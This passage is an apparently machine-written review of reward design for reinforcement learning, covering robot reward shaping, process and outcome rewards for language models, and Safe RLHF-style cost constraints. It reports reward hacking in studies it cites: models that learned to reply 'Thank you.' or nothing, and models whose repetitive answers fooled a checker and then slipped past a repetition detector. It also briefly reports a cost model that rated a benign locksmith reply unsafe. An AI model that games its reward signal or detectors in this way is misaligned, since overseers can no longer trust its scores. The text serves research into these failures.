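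Their checks can still provide a partial test, because most don't require a complete objective. People can agree that a guaranteed crash is worse than staying parked without agreeing on the value of a smooth ride. If a reward function clearly contradicts such a judgment, it is flawed, though passing any number of these comparisons doesn't prove it correct. The objection is stronger against the check for unsafe shaping, since deciding which terms are shaping requires some idea of the true reward.

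Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed this approach into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and the designer checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. The score is

(A − D)/√[(A + D + T_r)(A + D + T_h)]

where A is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and D the number on which they disagree. T_r counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and T_h pairs that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Exact potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

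In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above the parked car, whereas most people would presumably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

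The score gives every pair the same weight, so a reward can score highly and still be unsafe. Without the gamble, this reward would score a perfect 1. If the designer kept the gamble but added easy comparisons until 99 pairs agreed and only the gamble didn't, the score would be 0.98, but the reward would still favour a 10% chance of a crash. Designers should therefore include risky gambles and check which pairs disagree.

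Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the food-and-water game. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the game's true performance measure, so it may have been more reliable than a real person's judgement.

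*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft should land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, chose the better video clip in each of 148 pairs. All participants could see the returns for each pair, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The published mean and standard error for the five suggest that agents trained on one of their rewards landed almost every time and those trained on the other four hardly ever did, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

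Participants who saw the score reported a lower workload but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not see it. The 2026 study therefore also introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score that a program can maximise directly to learn a reward. Soft-TAC limits how much any one comparison can contribute. This reduces the damage from a wrong label, but it also means that misjudging a fatal crash can count no more than misjudging a slightly untidy landing.

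### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. Bahrpeyma describes Eureka, in which a model writes reward code, a program trains and evaluates agents with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Text2Reward generates code from a description of the environment and can use feedback to refine it. Automating trial and error in this way carries the risks that Booth and colleagues found in reward functions designed by people. Bahrpeyma warns that generated code may contain cycles that an agent can repeat to collect reward, badly scaled terms or unintended incentives at the end of an episode, and that choosing between candidates after short training runs can favour one that did well by chance.

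Coding agents have also written rewards for real robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents such as Codex and Claude Code a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and asked them to write a program that tells the two apart. For inserting a pin, the reward checks visual alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, it uses two camera views so that a failure that looks like a success from one angle isn't counted as one. People assess the reward before it is frozen. The coding agents then improve the robot's policy, but they can't edit the reward to raise its score.

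A success-or-failure reward gives no bonus for progress, so a policy can't collect one repeatedly by moving in circles. The policy can still exploit mistakes in the success test. Separate hard limits on the robot's positions and movements address safety. Crossing a limit counts as a failed task and triggers a reset.

The robots completed tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties within eight attempts in up to 99% of trials. If the attempts were independent, a 44% chance of success on each would give 99% overall. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attempts aren't independent, because the robot can respond to its last failure, and that they want to measure recovery as well as precision. Their main results cover success, time and the use of robots and computing, but don't include a separate count of how often a robot crossed its safety limits, which can't be worked out from the success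 rate.

Another approach is to let the model supply only a potential function for reward shaping. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko in which the potential is trained on comparisons of situations made by a model that interprets images. The potential changes during training, and Bahrpeyma could not confirm that policy invariance still holds given how the method updates stored rewards.

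### What to report

Combined return can rise while an agent gets worse at its task. For example, the robot that starts ten metres from its goal receives a proximity reward of 1/(1 + distance) at each step. Taking the direct route to the goal earns it about 9 from the goal reward and 2 from proximity. If it stops a metre short instead, it earns about 47 from proximity and nothing from the goal reward. A graph of combined return would therefore show an improvement from 11 to 47 if the robot learned to stop short of the goal.

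Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return separately. In a task like this one, the true return is the terminal return. Only three of the eight driving papers with shaping that they studied closely reported return at all. Most judged their agents by other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and comparing the training return with an outside criterion throughout training. Where no true reward exists, that criterion can be human judgement of trajectories not used in training.

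Violations need to be reported separately, even when the terminal return is available. The robot's direct route has a higher terminal return than the detour, so without crash rates, the route where the robot crashes would look better.

Bahrpeyma also recommends training with a deliberately wrong shaping signal. A designer could reverse the sign of the potential so that the robot is at first rewarded for moving away from its goal. If the shaping is exactly potential-based, the robot should still eventually return to its usual route and crash rate. If it doesn't, the software may be violating a condition of the theorem, such as zero potential at a crash, or the robot may need more training to overcome the misleading reward. The designer can distinguish between these explanations by computing the best policy exactly in a small version of the task, as Booth and colleagues did.

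Some rewards, such as Hao's penalty for passing close to a pillar, are meant to change the best policy, so a faulty signal should change the agent's behaviour. For these rewards, the test measures how many more collisions a faulty signal would cause.

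## Outcome and step rewards in training language models

Language models raise the same design problem as robots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the episode ends at an end marker or a length limit. The discount factor is usually 1.

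An outcome reward is a terminal reward, typically 1 if a program confirms the final answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a per-step reward, given for each reasoning step or tool call. Outcome rewards can be very sparse. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent works in turns, calling tools and reading the results, and receives a reward only at the last token of the interaction. If such an agent took 40 turns of 500 tokens each, it would receive one reward for 20,000 token choices.

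### Where step scores come from

Nobody can measure how far half a proof is from a correct answer, whereas a simulator can measure a robot's distance from its dock. Designers therefore usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps. Some of these models learn from people's judgements of individual steps, such as those in PRM800K, a large set of labelled maths solutions.

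A cheaper method has the language model finish the same solution many times from each step and counts the correct answers. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed after step 3 but only 2 of 8 after step 4, the steps score 0.75 and 0.25, and step 4 was probably a mistake. These scores measure the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct, so a wrong step can score high if the model often corrects its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels produced this way are often worse than human ones.

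The estimated chance of success is also a natural choice of potential. A proximity reward gives the model this estimate at every step, and a progress reward gives it only the change in the estimate.

### Why adding up step scores fails

Suppose a process reward model gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones, and a correct final answer earns 1:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Sum plus outcome | Minimum | Minimum plus outcome |
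|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Question restated six times, then an error | 0.9 six times, −0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When step rewards are summed, a model earns more by restating the question and then answering incorrectly than by solving it. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because two restatements earn more than a correct answer. The hovering robot has the same problem, and with a discount factor of 1, only the length limit stops the total from growing.

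*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in an attempt recorded during training, with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The process reward model scored several of the solving steps below zero. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gives all six solving steps negative returns. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely, until the model only plans.

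Their fix replaces the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. The idea comes from a common way of choosing among finished solutions, which judges each by its weakest step. In the recorded attempt, the worst score is −0.70 at step 7, so the first seven steps all get −0.70.

The change needs little new code. Before training, the software replaces each step score rᵢ with

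rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, and the usual sum then gives roughly the minimum.

Restating the question no longer increases the reward under this rule, but the table shows that "Thank you." scores higher than the correct solution because it contains no mistakes. With an outcome reward of 1, the correct solution scores highest again.

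### The experiment behind the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 maths problems, with eight responses per problem at each update. They compared step scores alone, checked answers alone, and a combination in which only a tenth of the problems had checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, using the minimum wherever step scores were involved:

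| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum instead of the sum, runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps as runs that used checked answers alone.

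For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the advantage of combining the rewards comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model scored 82.5 when trained with both rewards and 60 with either one alone. Without AMC23, the average scores of the three versions are within a point of each other. For the other two models, combining the rewards still has a clear advantage when AMC23 is excluded.

The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to give replies such as "Thank you." or nothing, and every run with this reward eventually failed. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the later collapse. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite phrase gets the same score whether it opens a reply or is the entire reply.

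Models can also exploit outcome rewards that come from an answer checker. In a run that combined outcome and step rewards but doubled the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive responses no reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

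### Dividing a final score among tokens

Another way to make feedback more frequent is to divide up the final score. Researchers have tried this mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's score for each complete response.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the reward model's score for a response among its tokens using the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the score. If a response scores 6 and a token has 20% of the attention, the token earns 1.2.

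They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because it is potential-based shaping, with the share of the score assigned so far as the potential. It isn't strictly potential-based shaping, because the potential ends at the full score instead of zero and depends on text that the model hasn't written yet. The conclusion still holds without discounting, because the shares add up to 1 and the token rewards therefore add up to the final score. Adding them to the original reward doubles every response's total, and replacing it with them leaves every total the same, so the ranking of responses doesn't change in either case. With a discount factor below 1 the argument fails, because a good response would get a higher total if the attention fell on its early tokens.

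However, RLHF usually includes a per-token penalty for drifting away from the original model, and doubling the score would weaken that penalty by comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore mix the two rewards in proportions that keep the total constant.

They compared average reward during training on three tasks:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
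| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Dividing the final score equally among the tokens gives no information about which tokens mattered, yet it accounts for most of the gain in dialogue. The timing of rewards alone can evidently help, though it did not help with the reviews. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, training on the final score became unstable, while every version that spread the score across the tokens stayed stable.

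Attention shares all have the same sign, so one bad sentence in a good response still receives a positive reward. *RED* (2024) also redistributes a whole-response score and cites potential-based shaping as justification. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance. It instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each piece of text with what it adds to the score, averaged over the possible combinations of other pieces. None of these methods can correct a wrong final score.

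### When outcome rewards are enough

Several results favour outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained the reasoning model with rewards based on checking its answers, and listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

Outcome rewards can train a model to judge steps well. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward only for the prediction. A small model trained this way on 3,200 solutions scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. A year earlier, Cheng and colleagues' process reward model, trained on human step labels, had scored 57.5.

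The picture is different for a very small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems. Its step reward was the share of steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. They varied the balance between this and a reward for the final answer:

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
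|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Step rewards helped a lot here, but a small amount of step reward gave worse results than none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the step and outcome rewards conflicted, although ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the worse result. The two rewards also overlap, since the last step of a reference solution usually produces the answer.

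High accuracy did not always come with sound reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically valid, compared with 40% from the model trained on answers alone and 60% from the model trained on the 90/10 mixture. The steps-only solutions tended to be rambling and contradictory.

Step rewards help agents more on longer tasks, as they did for the household robots in *ERA*. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained search agents with a progress reward at each turn, based on how much the draft answer improved. Rewarding only the final answer lowered performance by about 4% on questions that need one fact and 15% on questions that need several.

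Other methods derive per-step training signals from outcomes. One finds states that several attempts reached and compares what happened next in each attempt. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers still judge these methods mainly by final success. This measure can miss safety problems, because an agent can do damage before it succeeds.

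### Harm as a separate cost

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Crowdworkers labelled responses as safe or harmful, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. The Lagrangian method then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit.

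Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. Researchers added new attack prompts after the first round, so the improvement wasn't due to the constraint alone. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight.

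A robot's crash count can't go below zero, but this cost can, and that weakens the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. Their method, RePO, counts negative costs as zero, so extra caution on one prompt can't pay for harm on another. It raised the share of safe responses:

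| Model and judge | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

RePO performs better under both the cost model and GPT-4, but the absolute figures from the two judges differ greatly. The cost model also guided RePO's training, so its evaluation is less independent than GPT-4's. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

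*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test before release. The method estimates the trained model's average cost on prompts held back from training, adds a margin for statistical error, and rejects the model if the total exceeds the limit. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, it released no unsafe model in 30 trials, though a true failure rate just under 10% could also produce that result. The guarantee applies to the average cost assigned by the cost model and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test used.

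All these methods therefore depend on the cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply that advised calling a locksmith. Rankings can add to the problem because five responses give ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, so training can push the cost of the least safe of several harmless responses above zero.

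Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safety labels alone. *Safe RLHF* had also tried a classifier and found that it reduced harm much less than a cost model trained on rankings and labels. The two studies used different data and penalties, so their results don't show whether a classifier or a cost model is better.

Pandit and colleagues also returned to a fixed penalty, applied only when the average cost exceeds its limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight of R/ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. For example, rewards of up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01 would require a weight of 1,000. Their theorem also allows rewards as low as −R, but the same argument then requires twice the weight. In practice they used a moderate weight, and people preferred the resulting model's responses in about 60% of comparisons.

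*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates text. Like a safety filter, the method protects users only while it is in use.

### What carries over from robots

Returns add up the same way in language model training, so the problems of hovering and of limits on average harm also arise. Potential-based shaping is simpler for text because, with a discount factor of 1, an ordinary progress reward already has the required form if the potential is zero at the end.

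The results on distance, bearing and closing speed don't carry over to language models. The nearest substitute for distance is an estimated chance of success, but a model has to learn to estimate it, and training steers the language model towards text for which the estimate is too high. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the process reward model as the language model changes. That would correct some errors, but it would also change the reward during training, and Bahrpeyma finds the guarantees for shaping harder to establish when the reward changes.

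Steps are also defined differently: a robot's step ends at a time set by a clock, whereas a language model's output can determine where a reasoning step ends. One version of Cheng and colleagues' training happened to penalise responses with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps.

Software can return a language model to any point in its text and let it continue many times, which makes it possible to estimate the chance of success from that point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for robots, because nobody can reset a real robot to an arbitrary state. Language-model agents lose this advantage once they act outside a sandbox, since software can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.
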